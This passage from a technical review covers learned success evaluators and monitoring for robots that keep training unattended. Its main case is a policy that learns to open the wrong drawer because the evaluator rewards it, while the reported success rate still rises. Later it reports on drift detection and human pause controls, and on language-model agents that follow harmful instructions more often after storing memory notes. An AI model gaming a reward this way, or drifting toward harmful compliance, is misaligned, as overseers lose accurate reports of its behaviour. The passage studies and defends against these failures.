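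The starting policy came from human-style demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Each training run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with Robometer's estimate of success as the only reward. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training but rewarded how far the middle drawer had actually opened. They then tested each policy on 512 attempts and took the true outcomes from the simulator, which Robometer couldn't access.

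Robometer training raised task success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Both increased in all five runs. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points. Wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

The researchers also tested policies on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, using 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
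|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer (explained below) | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

After Robometer training, the physical arm opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. Its success rate still rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, so a team that tracked only that rate would have concluded that training was working.

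All the policies trained in simulation, so the hardware trials show that the habit carries over to a real arm, but not how quickly a robot would acquire it through physical practice. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 points for the gap between Robometer and true completion on the arm.

### Why the usual accuracy test missed the problem

A common measure of an evaluator is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, but when the only failures included were wrong-object failures, its AUROC was 0.539, close to guessing.

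The overall figure is a weighted average. The starting policy failed 424 times, with 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76, because most of the average comes from the many attempts that achieved little, which are easy to score.

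Luo and colleagues traced the problem to how Robometer handles the instruction. They scored the same videos again after changing "middle drawer" to "top drawer". Attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher, averaging 0.75 against 0.60 for those that opened the top one. When they changed the instruction to picking up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero. Robometer's scores therefore depend on the kind of action, but depend little on which drawer the instruction names.

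This seems to conflict with a result from Lee and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation between an evaluator's accuracy and the performance of the policies it trained. They concluded that accuracy on stored videos is a good guide to an evaluator's usefulness. But they compared evaluators that ranged from untrained to fully trained, and measured only task success. Average accuracy can help a team choose an evaluator, but it doesn't show which failures a policy will learn from that evaluator.

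### Why training favours high-scoring failures

The drawer result follows from a standard idealisation of reinforcement learning. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces a particular attempt τ, and r(τ) the evaluator's score for that attempt. Training looks for new probabilities π(τ) that maximise

E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the sum of π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over all attempts. A large β puts a large penalty on that movement, so training changes the policy only a little.

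At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(τ) is zero:

r(τ) − β[log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) + 1] − μ = 0

Here μ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the same for every attempt. Adding up all the attempts with the same outcome c gives that outcome's new frequency:

p_new(c) = p_old(c) × M_c / M

M_c is the mean of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's attempts with outcome c, and M is the mean over all its attempts. The formula depends only on how often the starting policy produced each outcome and how its attempts were scored, not on the outcome's true value.

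The table shows it applied to the drawer task, with the real starting frequencies, invented scores and β = 0.5. For simplicity, all attempts with the same outcome get the same score.

| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Old share × exp | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.424 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.839 | 46% |

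The evaluator in this example correctly ranks successes above wrong-drawer failures, but both become more common because both score well above the average of 0.25. Attempts that achieved little become less common. When β is large, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, so an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is higher than the mean over all attempts.

Stronger training, meaning a lower β, can raise the success rate at first and then reduce it. If wrong-drawer failures score 0.65, slightly more than successes, the success rate still rises from 17% to 30% at β = 0.5 and to 42% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05 it falls to 31%, and the robot opens the wrong drawer in 69% of attempts. A rising success rate early in a run therefore doesn't show that the reward is sound.

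Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse when training could only choose which of 24 fixed noise patterns the policy started from. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

The formula only models changes in how often existing behaviours occur, whereas real training can also produce new ones. Its predictions were still fairly close. With β chosen to match the actual gain in reward, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2.

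### Testing an evaluator before training

Because the prediction uses only the starting policy's attempts, a team can make it before any training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the evaluator.
4. Reject or repair the evaluator if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

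On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is between the mean for wrong-object failures and the mean for all attempts. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and all attempts averaged 0.32, a difference that predicted the increase.

Fewer outcomes competed in a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the target, and those were the two outcomes to compare. Luo and colleagues made predictions for three arrangements of the cubes before training. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had flagged and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

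The check gave the right answer in all nine studies that used it, and in seven of them the prediction was made in advance. It takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with the 5,040 attempts in one training run. It would also have worked on the physical arm. In videos of the starting policy's 120 trials, wrong-object failures had a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials.

The check misses any type of failure that nobody thought of beforehand or that the starting policy didn't produce. If 512 attempts contain no example of a certain failure, it could still happen about once in 170 attempts. Training can make even a rarer failure much more common. If the table's example also included a failure that happened once in 500 attempts and scored 0.9, that failure would account for 13% of attempts after training at β = 0.1.

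### Removing the reward for the wrong object

A wrong-object failure scores well because something in the scene has moved as if the robot had done the task. To remove this effect, Luo and colleagues changed the images that Robometer received. After each simulated attempt, they reloaded the saved state for each of the eight frames, put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, and rendered the frame again. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed it beside an unchanged cabinet.

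With these images, the mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes stayed at 0.61. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points without a clear increase in wrong-object failures. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the problem, the success rate rose from 19% to 82%, and the final policies never stacked the decoy in the tests.

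Two simpler remedies failed. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not fix the problem. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm stopped the policy from learning, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

Re-rendering needs the exact state of every object, so a robot without state sensors can't use it during physical practice. A more practical option is a small classifier trained on labelled attempts at the robot's own task. Luo and colleagues built one from 384 attempts, of which 91 were successes. Six training runs that used this classifier as the reward, from a different starting policy, raised success by an average of 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Their labels came from the simulator, but a person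 who spent ten seconds on each video could label 384 attempts in about an hour. Some of the labelled attempts came from policies trained against a learned reward, so the classifier's training data included the kind of failure that such training encourages.

### Exploited rewards and uninformative rewards

In reward hacking, a policy earns high scores without doing the task. Training can also fail because the scores hardly change, leaving the policy with nothing to learn from. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two failures by comparing the progress an evaluator reported with the robot's actual progress.

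The SOLE-R1 evaluator writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video before it estimates the robot's progress. In tests on 40 tasks, policies began with random movements, and the evaluator's estimates were their only reward. Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the evaluator, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro.

When GPT-5 or a Gemini model supplied the reward, failed training usually ended with high reported progress and little real progress. With SOLE-R1, both were usually low. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

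| Main cause of the error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances, such as a gripper near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

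In an unattended run, an exploited reward is a more serious problem than an uninformative one. An uninformative reward wastes a night, but the reported success rate stays low, so someone will investigate. With an exploited reward, the reported success rate rises while the policy practises the wrong behaviour for hours. A team should therefore accept more missed successes in exchange for fewer false positives.

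The training data seems to affect which problem occurs. When Schroeder and colleagues removed realistic failed attempts from SOLE-R1's training, exploitation increased substantially. When they removed the written explanations, the scores became flatter and noisier. They warn that policies can still exploit the full version in unfamiliar conditions, and that physical robots need separate limits and monitoring.

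A better prompt can also reduce false positives. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using an unmodified VLM to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The reported reward climbed during training, but the robot never completed the task.

They then had another VLM rewrite the instruction. It received examples of scoring mistakes on a few labelled demonstrations and proposed new wording, which the program kept if it improved

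(share of negatives scored correctly) + 0.01 × (share of positives scored correctly)

Because positives carry little weight, the main aim is to avoid false positives. But this also means that a useless instruction that rejects everything scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. The researchers therefore repeated the search from different starting points and kept the best result. The rewritten instructions improved learning across their simulated tasks, and the method worked on a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot.

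All the negative examples came from earlier moments in successful demonstrations. The evaluator learns from them that a nut on its way to the peg isn't a success yet, but none of them show an attempt on the wrong object. A team using this method should add examples that do.

### How the wording of the task changes the score

An evaluator can also give the same video contradictory scores when the instruction is reworded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scored the same attempt 1 or 5 depending on the wording of an instruction to put a radish in a pink bowl. The paper's benchmark, RoboRMBench, contains 2,390 test cases built from videos of real robots, with 21,673 rewordings of the instructions. Three language models checked each rewording, and any one of them could reject it for changing the meaning.

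The researchers counted how often the same video received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

| Evaluator | Different words | Different sentence structure | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
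| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |

These contradictions affect which attempts a training program would favour. Jeung and colleagues had each evaluator pick the best of 20 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same average error, but the attempts Claude picked had a mean true score of 3.98, compared with 3.22 for Gemini's picks and 3.16 for random choice.

Averaging the scores from several wordings reduced contradictions but didn't eliminate them, and each extra wording requires another query. The researchers also trained a four-billion-parameter model to score consistently, with a penalty for variation between wordings. Its contradiction rate on the hardest rewordings fell from 20.0% to 5.7%. The penalty probably explains only part of the drop, because the 4B version of RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues trained without the penalty from a model of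 the same family, had a rate of 8.6%.

For a physical run, the team should fix the wording in advance and test about seven alternatives on stored videos, because using more than seven revealed few additional contradictions in the benchmark. A fixed wording keeps the scoring consistent during the run, but it may repeat the same error throughout. Videos for which different wordings produce different scores are good candidates for a person to review.

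### What a reported success is worth

An evaluator's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it recognises. Suppose both are 95%, and the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 950 fail:

- Correctly reported successes: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5
- Failures reported as successes: 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

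Only half of the reported successes are real, whereas 95% would be real if the policy succeeded half the time. False positives are therefore a particular problem early in training, when successes are rare. With off-policy learning, those early mistakes stay in the replay buffer.

Specificity can also fall when the evaluator stays the same but the robot's mix of failures changes. In 4,464 drawer attempts, the success test that Liang and colleagues recommend for Robometer accepted 73% of successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 2% of other failures. At those rates, the test would accept about 17% of all failures with the starting policy's mix, and about 32% with the mix after Robometer training. Freezing the scoring code, as ENPIRE does, prevents tampering but not this drop in specificity, so a specificity measured before the run may not hold throughout it.

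An evaluator that passes every check may still make errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 100 random checks is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 3%, so an evaluator with no errors in 100 checks could still have an error rate near 3%. With no errors in n random checks, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

The limit applies separately to each type of failure. If 50 of the 100 videos showed failures, the false-positive rate could be almost 6%. If only five showed the robot handling the wrong object, the evaluator could misjudge about 45% of such cases.

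### Which attempts a person should label

The audit below combines the check before training with regular samples during the run. Its sample sizes come from the arithmetic above. If a batch of 59 contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%. For a batch of 29 with no errors, the limit is about 10%.

| Attempts to label | When | How many | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts in a first pass by the starting policy | Before training | 120 to 500 | Failure types that score above average |
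| Staged examples of each serious failure | Before training, and after any change to the camera, wording or evaluator | About 30 per type | Errors on failures that the starting policy rarely produces |
| Random attempts scored as successes | At each audit | 59 | False positives |
| Random attempts scored as failures | At each audit | 29 | Missed successes |
| The highest-scoring attempts | At each audit | About 20 | New ways of exploiting the reward |

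To stage the examples, a person can steer the arm to open the wrong drawer, hold an object just above its target, or knock something over while completing the task. The list of serious failures should include completed tasks that had side effects, because a pass-or-fail label would hide those effects.

The highest-scoring attempts are worth reviewing because exploitation tends to appear there first. In one of the drawer studies, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, out of 20,992, were wrong-object failures. Attempts chosen for their high scores aren't a random sample, so the team should leave them out of its error-rate calculations.

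Only some of the five rows recur. Each audit during the run covers about 108 videos, which takes 27 minutes at 15 seconds per video. The person should label them without seeing the evaluator's score, preferably with a second camera angle that shows whether an object is resting on a surface or hanging above it. In RoboReward's benchmark, the people checking the labels saw the proposed score and another model's reasons for it, which may have made them more likely to agree with the score.

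The two random samples also give a better estimate of the true success rate. Suppose a robot makes 600 attempts in a night and the evaluator reports 240 successes, or 40%. The person finds that 85% of the sampled successes are real, and that 10% of the sampled failures were in fact successes. The estimated true rate is

0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.40

The reported success rate is exactly right, but about one in seven rewards went to a failed attempt. Comparing overall success rates would not have revealed these errors.

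How often to audit depends on how fast the policy is changing. When training began from the second starting policy in the drawer study, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Ten rounds would take 21 hours on a robot that makes one attempt a minute, so a daily audit might be enough at that pace. But Liang and colleagues' robot went from 20% to 85% success within 45 minutes, and a daily audit would come far too late for a policy changing that fast. A sensible schedule is one audit after the first hour, one before any new policy replaces the policy in use, and another whenever the average score jumps.

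If the evaluator gives a dangerous failure a passing score even once, the team should immediately stop training the robot on that evaluator's scores. For harmless failures, the team can set a limit in advance, such as 5% of reported successes, and pause training if the failures exceed it or if one type becomes more common from one audit to the next. Before training resumes, the team has to correct the scores already in the replay buffer and repair the evaluator. It can use the labelled mistakes to retrain the evaluator, but it then needs to label a new sample for testing, because the evaluator has already learned from the old one.

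## Detecting drift while training continues

Audits of the success evaluator show whether the robot's scores are right, but not whether the robot is slowly getting worse. Over a long run, each update changes the policy, the gripper wears, the table gets more cluttered, and a camera may slip on its mount. To detect such changes, a team needs the right measurements and enough attempts to tell a real change from luck.

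### Where drift comes from

In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) survey methods that let robots keep learning after deployment. They explain that a fixed policy becomes outdated because the surroundings, the robot's body, the available knowledge and the demands on the robot keep changing. Continued training also changes the policy itself. For someone planning a run, it is useful to distinguish these kinds of drift by what would reveal them.

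| What changes | What would show it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy forgets an old skill | A lower score on a fixed test of that skill | The robot no longer practises it, or gains on other tasks keep the average up |
| The policy picks up a new habit | Videos of successful attempts, or a change in force, speed or path | The habit earns reward |
| The body wears | A scripted movement that needs more motor current or ends further from its target | The policy learns to compensate |
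| A camera moves | A fixed mark on the table that appears at a different pixel | The policy and the evaluator both adapt to the new view |
| The surroundings change | An old checkpoint that does worse than it used to | The change is slow, or tests always happen at the same time of day |

Forgetting happens because a neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so an update that improves one can damage another. Training on a mixture of old and new data reduces the problem, but old data can be out of date. Domberg and Schildbach discard everything their robot recorded before a detected change and don't try to preserve old skills. They reason that a car whose tyres have lost grip would keep taking corners too fast if it went on learning from laps with good grip. Some forgetting is therefore useful, so the team has to list the skills the robot must keep.

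New habits are harder to detect because the success rate may rise as they form, as it did for the policy that learned to open the wrong drawer. The rate also does not fall when a robot starts slamming a drawer shut, because the robot still completes the task.

Wear can stay hidden for a long time if the policy adapts to it. Earlier research on software agents found that self-directed learning can go wrong through four parts of the agent: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflows. Nguyen and colleagues add the body as a fifth. If a robot's model of its own body is out of date, any safety check that simulates the robot becomes unreliable.

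A frozen checkpoint from the start of the run helps to separate these causes. The team alternates it with the current policy on the same test, so that both meet the same conditions:

- If only the current policy has got worse since the start, training caused the decline.
- If both have got worse, the likely cause is the body, a camera or the surroundings.
- If only the old checkpoint has got worse, something physical has changed and the current policy has adapted to it. Someone should inspect the robot even though its success rate looks fine.

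### When the robot chooses its own practice

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a robot that chooses what to practise may get a misleadingly high score by avoiding situations where it is likely to fail. Suppose it succeeds at one task 90% of the time and at another 30% of the time. If it practises both equally, its overall success rate is 60%. If it spends 90% of its attempts on the easier task, the rate rises to 84%, although neither skill has changed.

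FIND's preference for weak tasks has the opposite effect. With the same two tasks, its rule would assign seven attempts in eight to the weaker one, and the overall rate would fall to about 38%. But FIND chooses only among tasks that its VLM labels possible. If the VLM wrongly labels a task impossible for several hours, the task's recorded success rate still comes from its last 20 attempts, however old they are. A log should therefore include the number of attempts at each task and the time since the last one, and the average should give every task a fixed weight.

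The order of practice can also affect what a system learns. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied web-browsing agents that learn by keeping notes on earlier tasks. When tasks came in the usual order, roughly from easy to hard, one method raised the average success rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the order was shuffled, the rate fell by 4.5 points. Learning also made results vary more between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. These agents aren't robots, but a robot's task order depends partly on early luck, so one stable night of training is weak evidence that the next will be stable.

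### Repeated tests scored by people

The most direct check is to repeat the same test, from the same starting states, and have people score it. FIND's developers did this with 20 attempts at each of eight tasks. Twenty attempts are few. For a measured success rate p̂ in n attempts, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 48% to 85%. A drop from 18 successes in one such test to 14 in the next is weak evidence of drift, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four if the true rate had not changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true rate from 80% to 60%, a team needs roughly 80 attempts in each test.

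Averaging results across the eight tasks narrows the confidence interval but can hide the failure of a single task. With 160 attempts and an average near 72%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. If one task fell from 70% to zero, the average would fall by less than 9 points. The failure would be clear from that task's own result of no successes in 20 attempts.

These tests also take up practice time. FIND completed about 76 episodes an hour, and at that pace 160 test attempts take more than two hours. A team can shorten the tests by covering only the skills the robot must not lose, but the team then learns nothing about the others.

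### Counting failures between tests

Between human tests, a program can watch for a rising failure rate in the evaluator's scores. A cumulative-sum test suits this well because it adds up weak evidence from many attempts. Suppose the normal failure rate is 20% and the team wants to know if it reaches 40%. After each attempt n, the program updates a running total:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ)

where xₙ is ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 after a failure and ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 after a success. Each value measures how much better a 40% failure rate explains the result than a 20% rate does. The total never falls below zero, so a long series of successes can't cancel later failures. The program raises an alarm when the total reaches 4, which takes at least six failures.

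At a 40% failure rate, the total rises by an average of

0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29 ≈ 0.10 per attempt

so an alarm takes roughly 40 episodes. At 76 episodes an hour, that is about half an hour. If eight tasks share those episodes equally and only one gets worse, its own counter needs about four hours.

Each of the eight tasks needs its own counter. A single counter for all of them would not be faster, because the overall failure rate would rise only from 20% to 22.5%, and at that rate the total still falls on average. By a standard approximation, false alarms would occur about once every 500 episodes at most, or roughly once a night.

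The counter also depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator scores opening the wrong drawer as a success, the total falls as the robot makes this mistake more often.

### Prediction errors of a learned world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will sense next if it takes certain actions. Domberg and Schildbach use its mistakes as a sign that something has changed. At each step, their system predicts the next 15 steps and later compares the prediction with what happened. For one sensor reading x, the error is

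e(t) = (1/15) Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, for i from 1 to 15

where x̂ is the prediction. The system averages this over all readings and calculates a similar error for the reward. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the system reports a change. This needs no labelled failures and no list of possible faults, but it does need a world model that has already learned the normal situation well.

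The researchers weakened one joint of a simulated walking figure and cut the motor speed in one leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third. The system detected both changes quickly. It also reacted at once when the researchers moved a driving policy from simulation to a small physical car.

After the car had adapted, the researchers made a subtler change by putting socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20% because the car sometimes spun in corners, but the average sensor error barely changed. Averaging probably hid a clear peak in the error for the car's turning speed. For example, if a robot has 20 readings with equal errors and one error grows fivefold, the average rises by only 20%. Monitoring each reading separately would reveal such a peak but cause more false alarms.

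This method also detects slow wear poorly, because the rolling mean rises along with the error. A world model that continues to train will also learn to predict the worn robot, and its error will return to normal. To detect wear, a team should keep a frozen copy of the world model and compare its current errors with those from the first hour.

In these experiments, an alarm automatically started more training, which may be the wrong response to a broken part. Domberg and Schildbach give the example of an inspection robot with a faulty joint, which may need to adapt only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. In an unattended run, the alarm should pause training and notify a person unless the team has allowed the robot to adapt to that kind of change.

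### Detectors that watch each attempt

Runtime failure detectors estimate whether an attempt is going wrong while it is still under way. They are mainly meant to stop or correct that attempt, but the number of alarms per hour can also reveal drift.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a system that combines two complementary detectors. Many policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap, so one detector compares the overlapping parts and adds up the disagreement. A large total suggests that the robot is behaving erratically. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a later account of the system, presents the link between large disagreements and failure as its central hypothesis.

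A robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place has consistent plans, so this comparison misses the failure. Sentinel also uses a VLM to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. The VLM took 14 seconds to answer on average, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow to prevent a collision. An error the robot had learned through repetition would also produce consistent plans, so only the VLM could detect it.

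Other detectors look for signs of failure in what the policy receives or computes. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a VLA's internal features, using attempts people have labelled as successes or failures. Its hardware experiment used 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful attempts and treats unusual observations or actions as a warning.

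Both methods use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold from failure scores recorded during successful attempts. The threshold changes over the course of an attempt and is set so that a new successful attempt stays below it throughout with probability 1 − α. If α is 0.05, at most about 5% of successful attempts should cause a false alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026), a newer detector that judges each moment of an attempt, also sets its threshold from successful attempts at familiar tasks.

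The guarantee holds only if new attempts resemble those in the calibration set. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far actual false-alarm rates differed from a 5% target in simulation. The table includes two of its results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | What it needs | Reported result |
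|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, by Agia and colleagues | Successful attempts and a description of the task | Caught over 97% of failures |
| *SAFE* | Labelled successes and failures | AUROC of 0.78 on unseen simulated tasks |
| FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues | Successful attempts | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware, using the best score for each case |
| Time since the gripper last moved, tested by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Gripper position | Caught 88% of failures with 7.3% false alarms for one policy, and 52% with 7.0% for another |
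| A detector modelled on SAFE, tested by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Labelled successes and failures | 26.5% false alarms |

At 76 episodes an hour and a 70% success rate, a false-alarm rate of 26.5% means about 14 false alarms an hour, which is too many for a person on call to keep answering.

Changes in the scene can cause similar problems. FAIL-Detect still worked when Xu and colleagues raised a simulated camera by 10 cm during an attempt. On hardware, it sometimes flagged most attempts, including successful ones, when a towel was crumpled or had an unfamiliar colour. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added altered scenes and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate a detector like SAFE. With one VLA on a physical arm, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. But more than half of the attempts failed, so flagging every attempt would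 have scored 0.73.

These experiments all used fixed policies. In a robot that is still learning, an update can change how the robot moves and what the policy's internal features mean, so a threshold set before the update may no longer be right. The problem is smaller when the large model stays frozen, as in FIND, but the small correction policy still changes the robot's movements. After each update, a team should collect new successful attempts and recheck the false-alarm rate.

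Stopping an attempt at every alarm can also waste more time than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that one reset takes as much time as ten successful episodes. Under that assumption, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would save time only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. For the policy with the 88% detection rate, alarms in failed attempts came on average at step 133 of 220, when little time was left to save. Their calculation leaves out damage, and preventing damage can justify stopping even at much higher false-alarm rates.

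A program can detect drift by letting harmless attempts continue and counting the alarms. If 10% of attempts trigger an alarm in the first hour and 30% in the tenth, something has changed, even if many of the alarms are wrong. A person then has to find the cause. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could name the type of failure. On unfamiliar tasks with a physical robot, the detector was right 13% to 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

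### Four measures for a whole run

A test at the end of training doesn't show how much a robot got worse along the way. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures for tracking the robot over time. They divide the run into steps, each ending with an update, and let u be the average performance during a step.

**Adaptation rate** measures how quickly the robot recovers from a change. If Δ is the number of steps until performance is back to at least (1 − ε) of its earlier level, then

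η = 1/Δ

**Forgetting rate** is the average gap between the robot's best past score on each skill and its current score:

φ = (1/K) Σ (best score on skill k so far − current score on skill k)

where K is the number of skills.

**Transient cost** is the performance lost during recovery:

A = Σ (u before the change − u at step δ), for δ from 0 to Δ

**Safety-regression rate** is the share of all T steps at which the robot was outside the limits that its designers consider acceptable:

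σ = (number of steps outside the limits) / T

Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time before somebody knocks its camera. In the following hours, with one step per hour, it succeeds 50%, 60%, 70% and 78% of the time. If ε is 5%, recovery means reaching 76%, so Δ is 3 and the adaptation rate is one third per hour. The transient cost is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.62. At 76 episodes an hour, the robot has lost about 47 successes, and a test the next morning would show almost none of this loss.

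The forgetting rate can overstate forgetting because it compares the current score with the best one so far. Suppose a policy always has a true success rate of 70%, and a team tests it ten times with 20 attempts each. Its best result will be around 85% by luck alone. The measured forgetting would then be about 15 points, although the policy has forgotten nothing. Larger tests reduce this error, as does comparing with a fixed early checkpoint instead of the best score.

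The safety-regression rate counts only violations that someone has defined and a sensor can detect. It also gives a light scrape the same weight as a broken window, so a team should report serious events separately. Nguyen and colleagues offer the four measures as a reporting standard and say that no benchmark designed for self-evolving humanoids exists yet.

### Keeping every update within an admissible region

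The limits in the safety-regression rate come from what Nguyen and colleagues call the admissible region, the set of updates and resulting states that meet the robot's safety requirements. They include changes to the robot's perception, memory, task planning and body model as well as to its policy. Their proposal has five layers:

1. A trust region limits how far one update can change the robot.
2. A verification gate tests the updated robot in a simulator or world model.
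3. A monotonicity check rejects an update if any protected safety skill gets worse.
4. An alignment check compares the robot's current goals with what its operators want.
5. A human envelope lets people pause learning, return to an earlier version and protect certain parts from any change.

No humanoid system appears to enforce the monotonicity check, which is statistically difficult to do. With 20 attempts per skill, a real drop of 20 percentage points in the success rate can easily go unnoticed. Small losses can also accumulate. If each update lowers a skill's success rate by 2 points, comparing each version with the previous one won't reveal the loss, but after ten updates the rate will have fallen by 20 points. Each new version should therefore be compared with the same early checkpoint, and a person should decide when to replace that checkpoint.

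The verification gate gradually becomes less reliable as the robot wears, because its simulator represents the robot as it was at the last calibration. A trust region needs no such simulator, but it limits only the size of each policy update, so the policy can still drift far over many small updates.

### Safety can decline on harmless experience

A robot that practises only harmless tasks may still become more dangerous. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using language-model agents in a simulated household. The agents first carried out ordinary tasks and stored notes on how they had done them. The researchers then gave them harmful instructions and measured how often the agents followed them.

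The agents learn only through stored memory, and their weights never change. For each new task, a program retrieves a few relevant notes from that memory and adds them to the agent's instructions.

All seven models carried out harmful instructions more often when their prompts included notes from a fixed set of harmless tasks, with increases of 3 to 12 percentage points. When the notes accumulated during use, the rate rose early and did not return to its original level in any model. A control experiment replaced the notes with general instructions of the same length to test whether longer prompts alone had caused the increase.

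| Model | Harmful instructions carried out before | Change with notes collected during use | Change with other text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | +6.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | +6.7 points | −3.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | +7.8 points | No change |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | +2.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | +8.9 points | +0.4 points |

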